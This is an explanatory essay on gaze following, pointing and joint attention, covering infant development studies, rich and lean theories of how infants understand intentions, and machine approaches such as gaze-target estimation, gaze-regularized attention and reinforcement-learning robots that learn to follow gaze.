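# Whether imitating human attention patterns helps machines infer human intentions

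## What gaze following, pointing and joint attention are, and what machines imitate

Gaze following is looking where another person looks. Pointing deliberately directs another person's gaze. In joint attention, two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. Psychologists have studied these skills since the 1970s, mostly in infants, because they appear before speech and may be how children first come to understand other people's minds. Engineers now use the same cues in machines. Some programs find the object that a person in a photograph is looking at, some networks learn to concentrate their processing where people look, and some devices take their user's eye movements as direct input. It is still an open question whether these methods help a machine infer what a person is trying to do or only reproduce the outward behaviour. Much of the confusion arises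 because the same terms are used for different abilities.

### One look at a mug

A woman sits at a table with a mug, a kettle and a cloth on it. She looks at the mug. A man across the table notices, and he could conclude any of four things:

- her eyes have turned;
- she sees the mug;
- she means to make tea;
- she wants him to pass it to her.

These can easily occur without one another. She can turn her eyes towards the mug while daydreaming, without noticing it. She can see it and intend to wipe it with the cloth. She can want it passed to her so she can inspect a crack in it, rather than for tea. The man or a camera can see only her eyes turn, and everything else on the list has to be inferred.

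The fastest effect of seeing someone's eyes move is gaze cueing, in which the observer's attention jumps in the same direction. This doesn't require any idea of what the other person sees. In laboratory tests, a face on a screen looks left or right, a target appears on one side, and people respond faster when the target is on the side the eyes turned to. *Visual attentional orienting by eye gaze* (McKay, Grainger and colleagues, 2021) pooled 423 such effects in healthy adults and found the advantage under every variation of task and cue it assessed. The effect did not reliably differ between schematic faces and photographs of real ones. Schematic faces can't see, so this result fits the idea that gaze cueing is a reflex. But beliefs about minds can still influence it. *Mental State Attributions Mediate the Gaze Cueing Effect* (Morgan, Freeth and Smith, 2018) found that a correct gaze cue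 helped people spot changes in a display more when they believed the figure giving the cue could see.

In gaze following, the man looks where she is looking and ends up looking at the mug. *Gaze following* (Zeiträg, Jensen and Osvath, 2022) describes two tests for animals. In the easier one, a demonstrator looks up or to the side, and the experimenter records whether the animal looks the same way. Tortoises and geckos do. In the harder one, the demonstrator looks at something behind a barrier, and the animal has to walk round to find it. At the table, the equivalent would be leaning over to see what she is looking at behind the kettle. Many researchers take success on the barrier test as a sign that the follower has some grasp of another's line of sight. In work on machines, "gaze following" more narrowly means locating the point or object that a person in an image is looking at.

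Referential understanding means grasping that when a woman looks at a mug, her look is about the mug. An observer can look at the mug too without understanding this. An observer who does understand it will keep searching if he finds nothing interesting where her eyes point, and will not search if she turned her head with her eyes shut.

Joint attention requires more than gaze following. If one person looks at a mug and another notices, the first must also be aware that the second has noticed. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, reserves the term for cases like this, in which both know that they are attending together, and argues that great apes lack joint attention although they follow gaze well. Other studies use the term much more loosely. *Detecting joint attention events in mother-infant dyads* includes a table of working definitions,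 in which many studies count any moment when two people attend to the same object, without requiring eye contact, and a few count eye contact without requiring an object. Figures for "joint attention" from different studies may therefore not be comparable. Here the term has the strict sense unless the text says otherwise.

### From the look to the purpose

"She means to make tea" combines two ideas that psychologists distinguish, goals and intentions. A goal is the outcome an action is meant to bring about. An intention is a person's commitment to pursue a goal by a chosen action, so it includes both the end and the means. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) takes the distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman and adds a test. A child walks towards a closed box with new scissors, but someone else opens it first. If she is pleased, she wanted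 the box open; if she is upset, she wanted to open it herself with the scissors. Similarly, if the man made the tea before the woman moved, she might be grateful or annoyed, but her look at the mug would have been the same in either case.

Goals also form a hierarchy. Someone may pick up a mug to make tea, and make the tea to stay awake or to make a guest feel welcome. Each goal is also a means to the one above it, so "what is her goal?" has several correct answers at once. Her look is closest to the lowest goal, and it is evidence about the higher ones only because people tend to attend to what matters for what they are doing. In the model that Tomasello and colleagues propose, someone opening a box monitors the lid and the lock and may never notice the box's colour.

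In *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007) imagine two people walking and talking about the weather. One of them stops and points at a bicycle leaning against a tree. The other is baffled because he cannot tell what exactly she is pointing at (the bicycle, its seat, its colour) or why she is showing it to him. Common ground, the things that each knows the other also knows, would settle both questions. If the two had just been hunting for a lost bicycle, the same gesture would be clear. The paper distinguishes several intentions behind a single point. The pointer wants the other person to attend to something, wants him to do, know or feel something as a result, and wants the two of them to recognise together that she wants this. The last is the communicative intention, which is the intention that another person recognise what one is trying to convey.

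Someone can want something without intending to communicate it. The same paper borrows the example of a guest who would like more wine but thinks it rude to ask, so she puts her empty glass where the host will see it. She wants him to notice the glass without realizing that she wants him to notice it. So "she wants him to pass the mug" may describe either a silent wish or a message. She sends a message if she first catches his eye, then glances at the mug and raises her eyebrows, but not if she simply looks at the mug.

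An observer can follow a pointing gesture to the right place without understanding what it means. Tomasello describes experiments in which a person hides food in one of two buckets and then points to the correct one. Apes sometimes look along the arm to the bucket but don't conclude that the food is in it. They seem not to realize that the human is pointing because they are searching for food.

The richer readings depend on theory of mind, the general ability to attribute states such as seeing, wanting and believing to others and to predict their behaviour from those states. This ability is especially useful when the other person has a false belief. If the man knows that the kettle is empty and that the woman thinks it is full, he should expect her to reach for the switch, not the tap. He couldn't predict this from the direction of her gaze alone, however precisely he knew it.

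### When infants begin to do these things

Modern attempts to date gaze following start with *The capacity for joint visual attention in the infant* (Scaife and Bruner, 1975), a preliminary study of how far babies in their first year follow changes in an adult's gaze. In the summary by Zeiträg and colleagues, following began at two to four months and every child did it by eleven. Experimenters later reported gaze cueing in newborns, but Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, point out that it appears only when the baby can see the eyes move, so sensitivity to motion may be enough to explain it. Many researchers now put the onset of following between three and six months. In a study of 118 infants, *Social and emotional contexts predict the development of gaze following* (2020), Astor, Lindskog and colleagues found that differences between infants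 at six months partly persisted at ten. Silverstein and colleagues, using still photographs in which only the eyes changed, found no following at six months, and at twelve and eighteen months found it only for looks to the left and right, not up and down. The age of onset evidently depends a good deal on the test. Babies reliably follow a look to the correct object at about twelve months and turn to find things behind them at about eighteen. Brooks and Meltzoff (2005), in *The development of gaze following and its relation to language*, found that nine-month-olds followed an adult's head turn about as readily when her eyes were shut as when they were open, while ten- and eleven-month-olds followed mainly when they were open. Babies begin pointing for other people at around eleven or twelve months. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues date the first understanding of intentions to about the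 same time, and the understanding of beliefs to about age four.

### Three things called imitating human attention

With a camera in the man's chair, a machine can locate what the woman is looking at. *SeetaPsych v1.0* (2026), an open-source toolkit for measuring behaviour from video, needs only the image and a rectangle around the person's head. It produces a heatmap of likely gaze targets and a single point in pixel coordinates. With two people in view, it adds one of five labels, such as "Share" or "Mutual". For the table scene, the result would be a dot on the mug. Programs of this kind have become very good. *PAGE* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that beats human judges on seven of nine measures and closes at least 60% of the remaining gap on the other two. The paper calls the task "crucial to understanding human attention and intent", but the nine measures concern gaze.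 A perfect score would establish that she is looking at the mug, but not whether she intends to use it for tea, wash it or pass it.

A different line of work aims at the network's own processing, and here the word "attention" causes real trouble. Most current networks for images and language are transformers, a design built around an operation that its inventors named attention. The operation is a weighting. The network cuts the picture into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. To update one patch, it scores every patch for relevance, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average. The weight on patch *i* is

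w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

where q is a list of numbers computed from the patch under update, k_i is one computed from patch *i*, and d is the length of these lists. A large network repeats this in layer after layer, with several sets of weights in each, so there is usually no single spot where it "is attending". The psychological state of attending to a mug, which a person can notice, sustain and share with someone else, is a different kind of thing. A high weight on the mug patch is not evidence of it.

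Engineers can still push the weights towards human ones. In gaze regularization they record where a person looked, convert the record into shares of looking time, and add a penalty for the mismatch:

total loss = task loss + λ · D(p, w)

Here p is the human distribution, w is the network's, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i / w_i), which is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose the woman's gaze goes to the mug 80% of the time, the kettle 15% and the cloth 5%, while the network's weights are 30%, 30% and 40%. The penalty is about 0.58. If training moves the weights to 70%, 20% and 10%, it drops to about 0.03. The drop would be the same if her gaze were the same but she were about to wash the mug, so any connection between mug and tea has to come from the task loss, for instance from training the network to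 predict what she does next.

The remaining approach takes the user's own gaze as an input. Smart glasses can record the wearer's view and the point she is looking at, and pass both to an assistant. Systems for cars are similar. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes one that estimates gaze direction from a camera pointed at the driver's face, maps it to a point in the image of the road, and chooses among the objects near that point. The system combines this geometric evidence with a weight for each class of object, using a measure of uncertainty to control how the two are combined. Identifying what someone is looking at can therefore depend on assumptions about which things are worth looking at. The system identifies an object on the road but does not infer what the driver intends to do about it.

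Robots can also display human attention cues, but better cooperation as a result is weak evidence that the robot has understood anyone. In *Effects of Responding to, Initiating and Ensuring Joint Attention in Human-Robot Interaction*, Huang and Thomaz had twenty students teach a humanoid robot called Simon the names of coloured objects. For half of the students, Simon turned its gaze to whatever object they pointed at or named. Those students made 0.2 teaching errors on average, compared with 2.9 for the others, because Simon's gaze let them see what it had registered. Simon detected their pointing from a printed marker on a paper pointer.

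### Why it matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the aims of the people they serve, but people state only a fraction of those aims. Someone who asks a household robot for tea does not add that it should use the clean mug and keep the kettle away from the toddler. The system has to infer the rest, and looking and pointing are an appealing source of evidence because people do both all day without effort. How much a machine can learn from them depends on which view is right in a dispute that began with infants. One view is that sharing attention leads to an understanding of intentions. Another is that gaze following needs no understanding of minds. A third is that attention is evidence only to a reasoner who already has a model of what people want and how that guides their eyes.

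## The view that sharing attention leads to understanding intentions

In the months around their first birthday, most babies start following other people's gaze, holding things up for people to see, and pointing. The rich interpretation is that babies do these things because they understand that other people have intentions, or that doing them soon leads to that understanding. The lean interpretation is that reflexes and learned associations are enough to explain these behaviors.

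The rich view therefore contains two claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other. The first is that shared attention expresses an understanding the child already has. The second is that shared attention helps to produce that understanding, so a child who shared attention less would come to understand people later or less well. If the second claim is true, training a robot to follow attention and point might help it understand intentions. If only the first is true, the robot would just be copying the outward sign of understanding.

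### Four versions of the view

Michael Tomasello and his colleagues in Leipzig make the boldest claim about what one-year-olds understand, which is that by about twelve months infants see others as intentional agents, who have goals and attend to things because of them. When a baby points for an adult, they argue, she is trying to change what the adult attends to, knows or feels. They give motive as much weight as intelligence, because they think human infants want to share and to help. They concede that one- and two-year-olds may have only a rough version of the communicative intention, since children that young don't seem to do anything like the guest who wants a refill and leaves her empty glass where the host will see it.

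Simon Baron-Cohen's *Mindblindness* (1995) attributes our understanding of other minds to specialised mechanisms in the brain. An eye-direction detector finds eyes, works out where they point, and registers that their owner sees what is there. A separate intentionality detector interprets movement in terms of goals and desires. A shared-attention mechanism combines the two into three-way representations, such as "Mum sees that I see the bus", and feeds them to a theory-of-mind mechanism, which deals with pretending, knowing and believing. In this model, shared attention triggers the later ability. *Neural substrates of shared visual experiences* describes the step as a conversion that happens through linguistic interaction, sometime between the ages of one and four. The model derives goals from movement, never from the eyes alone, and the shared-attention mechanism lets the child connect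 those goals with a look.

Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" hypothesis holds that infants use their own experience to understand other people. A baby knows that the world goes dark when she shuts her eyes, and she can use this to interpret an adult's closed eyes. Meltzoff and Brooks (2007), in *Eyes Wide Shut*, use the hypothesis to argue against an inborn eye detector. If infants had one, nine-month-olds should not follow an adult whose eyes are shut, but they do. Twelve-month-olds no longer follow an adult with shut eyes but still follow one wearing a blindfold, although no eyes are visible in either case. Meltzoff and Brooks claim less for infants than Tomasello does. They doubt that even eighteen-month-olds can separate seeing from attending, as adults do when they learn to distrust the eyes of a basketball player who looks at one teammate and passes to another.

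Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy holds that when an adult makes eye contact with a baby or speaks to her in a sing-song voice, the baby expects to be taught something. She expects the adult's next look to refer to an object and the lesson to apply to other objects of that kind. *Who Leads and Who Follows* (Perapoch Amadó, 2025) summarises the theory as the claim that human communication is specifically adapted to pass on generic knowledge. Researchers have not settled whether six-month-olds need such signals before they will follow a look, and Zeiträg and colleagues report one study on each side. According to the theory, infants recognise that someone means to communicate, but they mostly learn about a kind of object, such as mugs. The theory explains little about what a particular adult wants with a particular mug.

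### What a pointing baby wants

Chris Moore and his colleagues proposed a simpler explanation of early pointing, in which the baby wants an adult to react warmly to her and has learned that pointing works. They observed that twelve-month-olds often point at things the adult is already looking at, so these points don't seem intended to redirect the adult's attention.

Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), in *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*, tested this by controlling what the baby got for her trouble. She sat facing a screen with six curtained windows. An assistant behind it opened a curtain and made a puppet dance or a string of lights flash. Once the baby pointed, an experimenter sitting beside her reacted for ten seconds in one of four ways:

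- she looked back and forth between the puppet and the baby, talking excitedly about what they were both seeing;
- she talked just as warmly to the baby about the baby, and never looked at the puppet;
- she looked at the puppet in silence;
- she picked at her nails.

Each baby received only one of these reactions, over ten trials. The analysis covered 75 babies and excluded another 26 who never pointed.

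Babies whose interest the adult shared pointed on more trials than any other group, but they pointed fewer times within each trial. Babies in the other groups tended to point again. Babies looked at the adult's face most when she stared silently at the puppet. Liszkowski and colleagues interpret the repeated pointing as an attempt to get the reaction the baby had originally wanted. If so, warmth directed only at the baby was not the reaction babies wanted.

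Points lasted somewhat longer when the adult shared the baby's interest than when she only beamed at the baby, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and Liszkowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may give Moore some limited support. On the first trial, only 12 of the 75 babies pointed more than once, and the groups did not differ reliably in how often they pointed. The difference emerged as the babies got to know the adult, as it would if they were learning from reward. A rat whose lever stops delivering food also presses harder for a while and then gives up. But a reward account still has to explain why the babies preferred the adult who was warm about the puppet, since a rater who did not know the hypothesis judged the two warm adults equally emotional.

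Later experiments by the same group make the reward account harder to defend. Tomasello and colleagues describe one in which the adult responded with delight to the wrong object, a little to one side of the one the babies had meant. The babies pointed again at the one they had meant. In another, an adult lost track of an object and began to search for it. Twelve-month-olds pointed to the missing object more often than to a distractor, without reaching or whining for it. A follow-up used two objects, one that the adult had put aside herself and one that had fallen without her noticing, and babies pointed more to the fallen one. As Liszkowski (2008) notes, pointing to inform an adult seems to require understanding that the adult needs help to reach her goal.

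Infants also interpret pointing by what they and the other person have been doing together. In a study that Tomasello and colleagues report, an eighteen-month-old and an adult were tidying toys into a basket when the adult pointed at one more toy. The child put it in the basket. If the two had instead been stacking rings on a post, the child brought the same toy over to stack it. When a second adult who had not been tidying came in and pointed the same way, the child did not tidy the toy away and seemed to take the gesture as an invitation to look. The gesture and the toy were the same each time, so the children must have got the purpose from the shared activity. This is good evidence that they understand something about purposes, but it also shows that the gesture alone is not always enough to infer the purpose.

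### Seeing through a blindfold

The main evidence for Meltzoff's version is an experiment in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others* (Meltzoff and Brooks, 2008). In it, 96 twelve-month-olds played with black cloths for a few minutes. For a third of the babies, the experimenter repeatedly raised a cloth to block their view of a toy. Another third played the same game with a cloth that had a window cut in it. The rest played with a cloth lying on the table. The experimenter then put on a blindfold, which the babies had not seen her wear before, and turned towards one of two objects. She did this four times. Babies scored +1 each time they looked first at the object she had turned towards and −1 each time they looked first at the other, so totals could range from −4 to +4. Babies whose view had been blocked averaged 0.12, compared with 0.69 for those who had looked through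 the window and 0.56 for those who had only played with the cloth on the table.

Eighteen-month-olds already know not to follow a blindfolded adult's head turns. In an experiment with 72 of them, some first looked through a trick blindfold that seemed opaque but was transparent from close up. These babies then did follow the blindfolded adult, with an average score of 1.04, compared with 0.12 for babies who had experienced a truly opaque cloth and 0.33 for those with no special experience.

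These scores are low for a scale that runs to 4, but the researchers assigned babies to groups at random, so the training caused the difference. Ordinary reward cannot explain the training's effect, because the babies had never watched a blindfolded adult turn her head and so had no chance to learn whether following her would be rewarded.

It is harder to say what the babies did learn. They may have assumed that the adult shared their own experience of not seeing, or they may have learned that nobody can see through the cloth. Meltzoff and Brooks see special merit in a third possibility, that babies learned an abstract rule about a viewer, a barrier and an object, which applies equally to themselves and to others. A creature could use that rule without any notion of what seeing is like. Even on the most generous reading, the baby knows only whether the adult can see.

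Atsushi Senju and colleagues extended the method in a follow-up study. Eighteen-month-olds wore either an opaque or a trick blindfold, then watched an actor wear the same kind during a puppet show (Bownds, 2011, *Do 18-month old humans have a theory of mind?*). Senju and colleagues concluded that the infants used their own experience to judge what the actor could see, and updated their idea of what she believed.

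### From the first year to the fifth

Researchers have followed children for years to test the claim that shared attention gradually produces an understanding of minds. In *Connecting the dots from infancy to childhood* (2015), Brooks and Meltzoff tested the same children at ten and a half months, two and a half years and four and a half years. At the first visit, they measured how well each baby followed an adult's look to a toy. At the second, parents ticked off the words their child used, and the researchers counted those for mental states, such as "want", "sad" and "think". Children knew about ten such words on average, according to *From Understanding Eyes to Understanding Minds*, an account from I-LABS, the institute where the two work. At the last visit, the children took theory-of-mind tests. In one, a doll called Sally puts a penny in a box and leaves, another doll moves the penny,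 and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

Babies who followed looks better went on to use more mental-state words, and children who used more of those words did better on the tests at four and a half. These links held after the researchers controlled for general language and the mother's education. Language may explain most of the connection between following looks and doing well on the tests. A baby who looks where her father looks as he says "cup" has a better chance of learning the word, and learning words like "think" may later help her with the Sally test. In an earlier group, Meltzoff and Brooks found that babies who both looked at the right toy and vocalised at it, at ten or eleven months, had an average of 521 words at age two, compared with 327 for the others.

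Other studies also support this view. Charman and colleagues (2000) found that children who shifted their gaze more between a person and an object at 20 months did better on theory-of-mind tests at 44 months, though the study had only thirteen children. Sodian and Kristen-Antonow (2015), with a larger sample, found that infants who pointed to share interest at 12 months understood false beliefs better at 50 months, after controlling for gender and language. By contrast, the first experiment in *Testing the stability of theory of mind* (Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues, 2020) found no link between infants' grasp of intentions and false beliefs at 14 and 18 months and their grasp of false beliefs at four or five years. This result is a problem mainly for the claim that infants already have this understanding, because early scores that measured it should have predicted the later ones.

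Even strong correlations like these don't establish the cause. Astor and colleagues found that six-month-olds with a secure attachment to their mothers followed gaze more, and that ten-month-olds did so more if their mothers had few symptoms of depression. A warm, attentive parent may encourage a baby to follow gaze and, two years later, talk to her a lot about feelings. The two abilities would then be correlated even if neither contributed to the other. Which early skill researchers measure also matters. Beier and Spelke (2012), in *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze*, cite a study in which ten-month-olds' understanding of looks was correlated with how much they took part in shared attention but not with how well they followed gaze.

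Better causal evidence comes from experiments that last minutes. Henrike Moll and Tomasello had fourteen-month-olds play with two toys together with an adult, who then left the room while the child played with a third. When she returned, she looked towards all three and asked excitedly for "that one". The children tended to hand her the third toy, which was new to her. In another condition, the child only watched while the adult explored the first two toys by herself. These children could not tell which toy she meant, even though they had watched her for about half of each minute, far longer than the children who played with her had looked at her face. Playing with the adult therefore helped fourteen-month-olds more than watching her did, though by eighteen months children could work out which toy she meant from watching alone.

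### Whether joint attention is a kind of communication

Philosophers also ask what taking part adds to watching. In *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, the Oxford philosopher Laing (2026) contrasts two scenes in a lecture theatre. In the first, John watches a spaniel playing on the lawn outside. Jane notices and watches both the dog and John. John secretly notices her noticing, she secretly notices that, and so on. In the second, Jane notices John watching and catches his eye, he nods towards the dog, and they smile at each other. Only in the second scene are they attending together. Adding more layers of "she knows that he knows" doesn't turn the first scene into the second, and a one-year-old could hardly keep track of those layers.

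The philosopher Naomi Eilan answers that joint attention is communicative in itself. Each person addresses the other and feels invited to respond, and Eilan treats this connection as basic. Laing is sympathetic but finds this idea of connection too vague. Two strangers in a cocktail bar, each secretly charmed by the other and aware of being found charming, might seem to have it. Two security guards watching a shoplifter on a monitor might have no emotional bond and still be attending jointly. Laing proposes, more modestly, that looking at someone pulls at their attention, and that when two people's eyes meet, each holds the other's attention in a single act, as in a handshake. Whatever either does next is in the open between them. If one then looks at the dog, the other follows, and their eyes meet again, the dog is in the open too.

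On Laing's account, joint attention requires very little of an infant, who need not recognise anyone's intention to communicate. This makes it easier to believe that one-year-olds attend jointly, but it also makes joint attention weaker evidence that they understand intentions. The account is still compatible with the claim that joint attention leads to this understanding, and Laing says explicitly that it may help the understanding develop.

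A camera in the lecture theatre could record every covert glance and so hold more information than John or Jane had about who was looking at what. Even with better gaze estimates, it would still not be attending jointly with either of them. If Jane pointed at something for the camera, it would be like the adult who walked in after the tidying had started, with no shared activity to give the gesture a meaning. This limits how a watching machine can relate to people more than it limits what it can find out. The camera could also have recorded the tidying, and Moll and Tomasello's eighteen-month-olds worked out what was new to an adult just by watching her. A robot that meets people's eyes is a harder case, because Laing's handshake needs attention on both sides and it isn't clear that a camera turning towards a face is attending at all.

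### How roboticists took up the idea

Developmental robotics tries to build robots that acquire abilities in roughly the order children do. By the early 2000s, several groups had made joint attention an early goal, often defining it as two agents looking at the same object at the same time. Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner objected to this definition in *The challenges of joint attention* (2006). Following Tomasello, they argued that joint attention implies a shared intentional relation to the world. A robot would therefore need four abilities: detecting what others attend to, directing their attention (for instance by pointing), coordinating with them (as in taking turns), and treating them as agents with goals. Roboticists had made a good deal of progress on the first and very little on the last. By this standard, a robot that follows gaze perfectly has one of the four abilities, and engineers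 would still need another way to give it an understanding of goals.

Meltzoff's version has proved easier to program because it specifies where the understanding comes from. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* re-creates the blindfold study with 60 simulated learners. All of them learned from their own head movements what they would see after each turn. Twenty also practised with an opaque blindfold and learned a second model of what they would see while wearing it. Each learner then watched a mentor turn 45 degrees to one side, four times, and scored a point each time its own head turned at least 30 degrees towards the correct target. The learners interpret the mentor's turn using a model of what their own turns achieve, which they formed before they saw the mentor move.

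## The view that gaze following needs no understanding of minds

Psychologists who favour the lean interpretation think babies may need even less to follow gaze than the simulated learners in the blindfold study did. Chris Moore and Valerie Corkum argued in 1994 that a baby can learn to follow gaze because doing so is rewarding, without knowing what looking is. Jochen Triesch, Gedeon Deák and their colleagues later built this idea into computer models. Daniel Povinelli, who worked with chimpanzees, made the broader argument that most experiments said to reveal mind-reading could not do so, because a creature that knew only how bodies behave would pass them too.

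### How following a look comes to pay

Adults mostly look at things worth looking at, and babies find many of the same things interesting. Deák, Triesch and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to share*, describe how, starting at about three months, this could teach a baby to follow gaze. She enjoys looking at her mother's face and at bright objects. While she watches the face, her mother turns towards a toy. The baby gradually loses interest in the face, partly because a profile is less fun to look at than a face turned towards her, and she looks away. The toy is often the next thing to catch her eye, since it caught her mother's eye too. If her mother turned left, the baby has now turned left as well and found something nice to look at. After enough repetitions, the sight of the turned head alone makes her turn the same way.

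A standard rule for learning from reward makes this precise:

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

Q is the reward the baby expects from an action. The reward she gets, r, is 1 if she sees something interesting and 0 if she doesn't. The 0.1 is the learning rate, so each try moves Q a tenth of the way towards r. If Q starts at 0 and she sees something interesting the first two times she follows a gaze, Q rises to 0.1 and then 0.19. If she sees nothing interesting the third time, Q falls to about 0.17.

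Suppose that following her mother's look brings a reward 80% of the time and looking elsewhere brings one 20% of the time. After *n* tries of an action that brings a reward with probability *p*, the average value of Q is *p*(1 − 0.9ⁿ). After ten tries of each, the baby expects about 0.52 from following and 0.13 from looking elsewhere. A common assumption is that she then follows with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂))), where Q₁ is her expectation from following, Q₂ is her expectation from looking elsewhere, and β sets how strongly she favours the better option. With β = 5, she would follow about 88% of the time. Nothing in the calculation represents what her mother sees or wants. If her mother looked around at random, both actions would be rewarded equally often and the baby would never come to prefer following.

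Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, used a rule of this form with a much lower learning rate, 0.005. Their simulation always rewarded following and rewarded random looking half the time. Once learning had levelled off, the simulated infants followed about 75% of the time. They then added eye contact, which sped up learning by raising the expected reward and making the infant more alert. The simulation replaces the expectation of being taught, which natural pedagogy attributes to babies, with just a number between 0.5 and 1.5, labelled "communicative intent", that multiplies the reward.

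### Whether real homes provide the reward

The 80% and 20% above are invented, and the theory fails if real homes don't favour gaze following. Deák and colleagues checked by filming infants aged 3 to 11 months playing at home with a parent, then coding frame by frame where each of them looked. The babies rarely did what the researchers had expected, which was to gaze at their parents' faces, get bored, and turn to whatever the parent was looking at. When parents were handling objects, babies of every age spent over 60% of their looking time watching them do so. Parents mostly watched the baby.

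The reward did show up in the rarer moments when a baby glanced at her parent's face while the parent was looking at something else, usually the parent's own hands at work. Babies who then turned the same way saw something they liked more often than babies who turned elsewhere did. This was already true at three to five months, before babies can follow gaze, so gaze following can't have produced the pattern. The signal was weak, but learning from reward can work with a weak signal if it occurs often enough.

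The recordings also suggest that babies seldom follow a parent's eyes alone in daily life. Even the oldest infants rarely looked from a parent's face to a toy that nobody was touching. Deák and Triesch, in *Origins of shared attention in human infants*, describe an experiment in which one-year-olds who were busy with toys followed a parent's look on fewer than 10% of trials unless the parent also pointed or spoke. Laboratory tests may find more gaze following because they remove other interesting things to look at.

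Corkum and Moore tested the reward account more directly in *The origins of joint visual attention in infants* (1998). They rewarded some eight- and nine-month-olds for looking where an adult looked and others for looking the opposite way. Infants could learn to follow from about eight months, but following was easier to teach than looking the opposite way. Corkum and Moore concluded that simple learning could not fully explain how an adult's look becomes a signal. Infants may find following easier because they understand looking, but the advantage could also come from months of practice at home or from the way a moving head draws a baby's attention.

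### One learner for several stages

The psychologist George Butterworth proposed three successive mechanisms to explain how gaze following changes as babies grow. At six months, babies look to the correct side but tend to stop at the first interesting thing. Later they can ignore a nearer object and find the one the adult is looking at, if it is in view. Later still they turn to look behind them, which Butterworth took to show that they can represent a space they cannot see.

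In *A Unified Account of Gaze Following* (2012), Jasso, Triesch and colleagues reproduced most of this sequence with a single simulated learner. It sits facing a caregiver in a room of randomly placed objects, and once a second it chooses one of 96 places to look. More eye-catching places give a larger reward, which fades if the learner keeps looking. The caregiver looks at whatever is most eye-catching to her. The learner is late to follow her gaze to objects behind it because it gets less practice doing so. When something interesting is already in view, the learner usually looks at that, and only an occasional random glance backwards matches the caregiver's gaze.

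The model also learned to rely more on the caregiver's eyes than on her head, and to look back and forth between her and an object. Some psychologists treat both behaviors as signs that a child has begun to understand attention. The model looks back and forth because its response to the object weakens as it looks, while its response to the caregiver recovers. Jasso and colleagues point out that the model has no representation of itself, of the caregiver as a separate being, or of anyone's intentions.

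However, they built part of the developmental sequence into the model. Its ability to judge head and eye direction sharpens on a fixed schedule, faster for heads than for eyes, so it is not very surprising that it uses heads first. They also chose many of the settings to help reproduce the infant results. The model went through a phase in which it increasingly followed the head alone, which real infants did not show. Deák and colleagues describe simulations like this as "only proofs of plausibility", which seems right.

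### A robot that learned to follow gaze

Nagai, Asada and Hosoda (2002), in *Developmental Learning Model for Joint Attention*, taught a real robot with two cameras. A person sat opposite, held up an object and looked at it. The robot fed an image of her face through a small neural network, which output how far to turn the cameras sideways and how far to tilt them. If the cameras then pointed close enough to the object, the robot received a reward and the network stayed the same; otherwise, the network's connections changed by small random amounts. The person accepted rough attempts at first and demanded more accuracy as the robot improved, while the robot's blurred vision gradually sharpened. After training, it found objects in new positions on more than 90% of trials. Nagai and colleagues say that it reacts to the face "reflexively" and does not understand the meaning of attention.

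This robot needed someone to score its attempts, and babies mostly have no one to do that. Nagai, Hosoda and Asada removed the scoring in a second model, described in *How does an infant acquire the ability of joint attention?* The robot looks from the face to any brightly coloured object it can see, and whenever an object ends up near the centre of its view, it learns to link the face it saw with the movement it made. With ten objects present, it picks the right one only about a tenth of the time at first. But its wrong choices are scattered in all directions and roughly cancel out, while the right ones always pair the same face with the same movement. In simulated training based on 125 recordings from the robot, it learned to follow gaze reliably, first to objects within its initial view and later to objects outside it.

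Silverstein and colleagues report that a later version of the first robot, described by Nagai, Asada and Hosoda in 2006, learned to follow looks to the left and right before looks up and down. The training images varied more from side to side, so the network had more to learn from in that direction. This led to the prediction that babies would learn in the same order. Theories that babies follow gaze because they recognise an intention to communicate give no reason to expect this.

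### Testing the robot's prediction on babies

Silverstein and colleagues showed babies a photograph of a woman's face with identical objects above it, below it and on either side. The woman looked straight ahead for one second, then moved only her eyes to look at one of the four objects for two seconds. The researchers scored each baby by dividing the time the baby spent looking at that object by the time spent looking at all four.

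| Age | Babies | Average score, eyes left or right | Average score, eyes up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 12 months | 40 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 18 months | 20 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The article gives chance as 0.5, but a baby who looked at the four objects at random would score 0.25. *New evidence for learning-based accounts of gaze following*, an earlier paper by Silverstein, Westermann and colleagues on 16 twelve-month-olds, gives 25%. For the two older groups, the error seems to be only in the text, because testing the twelve-month-olds' left-right score against 0.25 gives a *t* statistic of about 3.8, close to the article's 3.72, while testing against 0.5 gives a large negative number. The older babies were therefore above chance for looks to the side and below chance for looks up or down.

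The six-month figures are a bigger problem. Silverstein and colleagues report that these babies did not differ from chance in either direction, but the printed averages are as high as the older babies' best score, and the *t* statistics don't match those averages whether chance is 0.25 or 0.5. Some of these numbers must be wrong. The claim that babies learn in stages depends on the youngest group failing, and the published figures don't show whether they did.

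The older babies may also not have been following gaze at all. A baby who ignored the woman's eyes but liked objects at the sides might spend 34% of her time on each of those and 16% on each of the others. She would score 0.34 for looks to the side and 0.16 for looks up or down, almost exactly what the twelve- and eighteen-month-olds scored. Silverstein and colleagues ran control trials in which a single object appeared after a cross, and babies found it equally well in every position. This shows that they could easily look up and down, but not which objects they prefer when there are four. In the earlier group of 16, the woman's eyes seem to have made very little difference to how long babies looked at the objects on either side. Babies looked at the left-hand object for an average of 213 milliseconds when her eyes turned left and 231 when they turned right. They looked at the right-hand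 object for an average of 300 milliseconds when her eyes turned right and 270 when they turned left.

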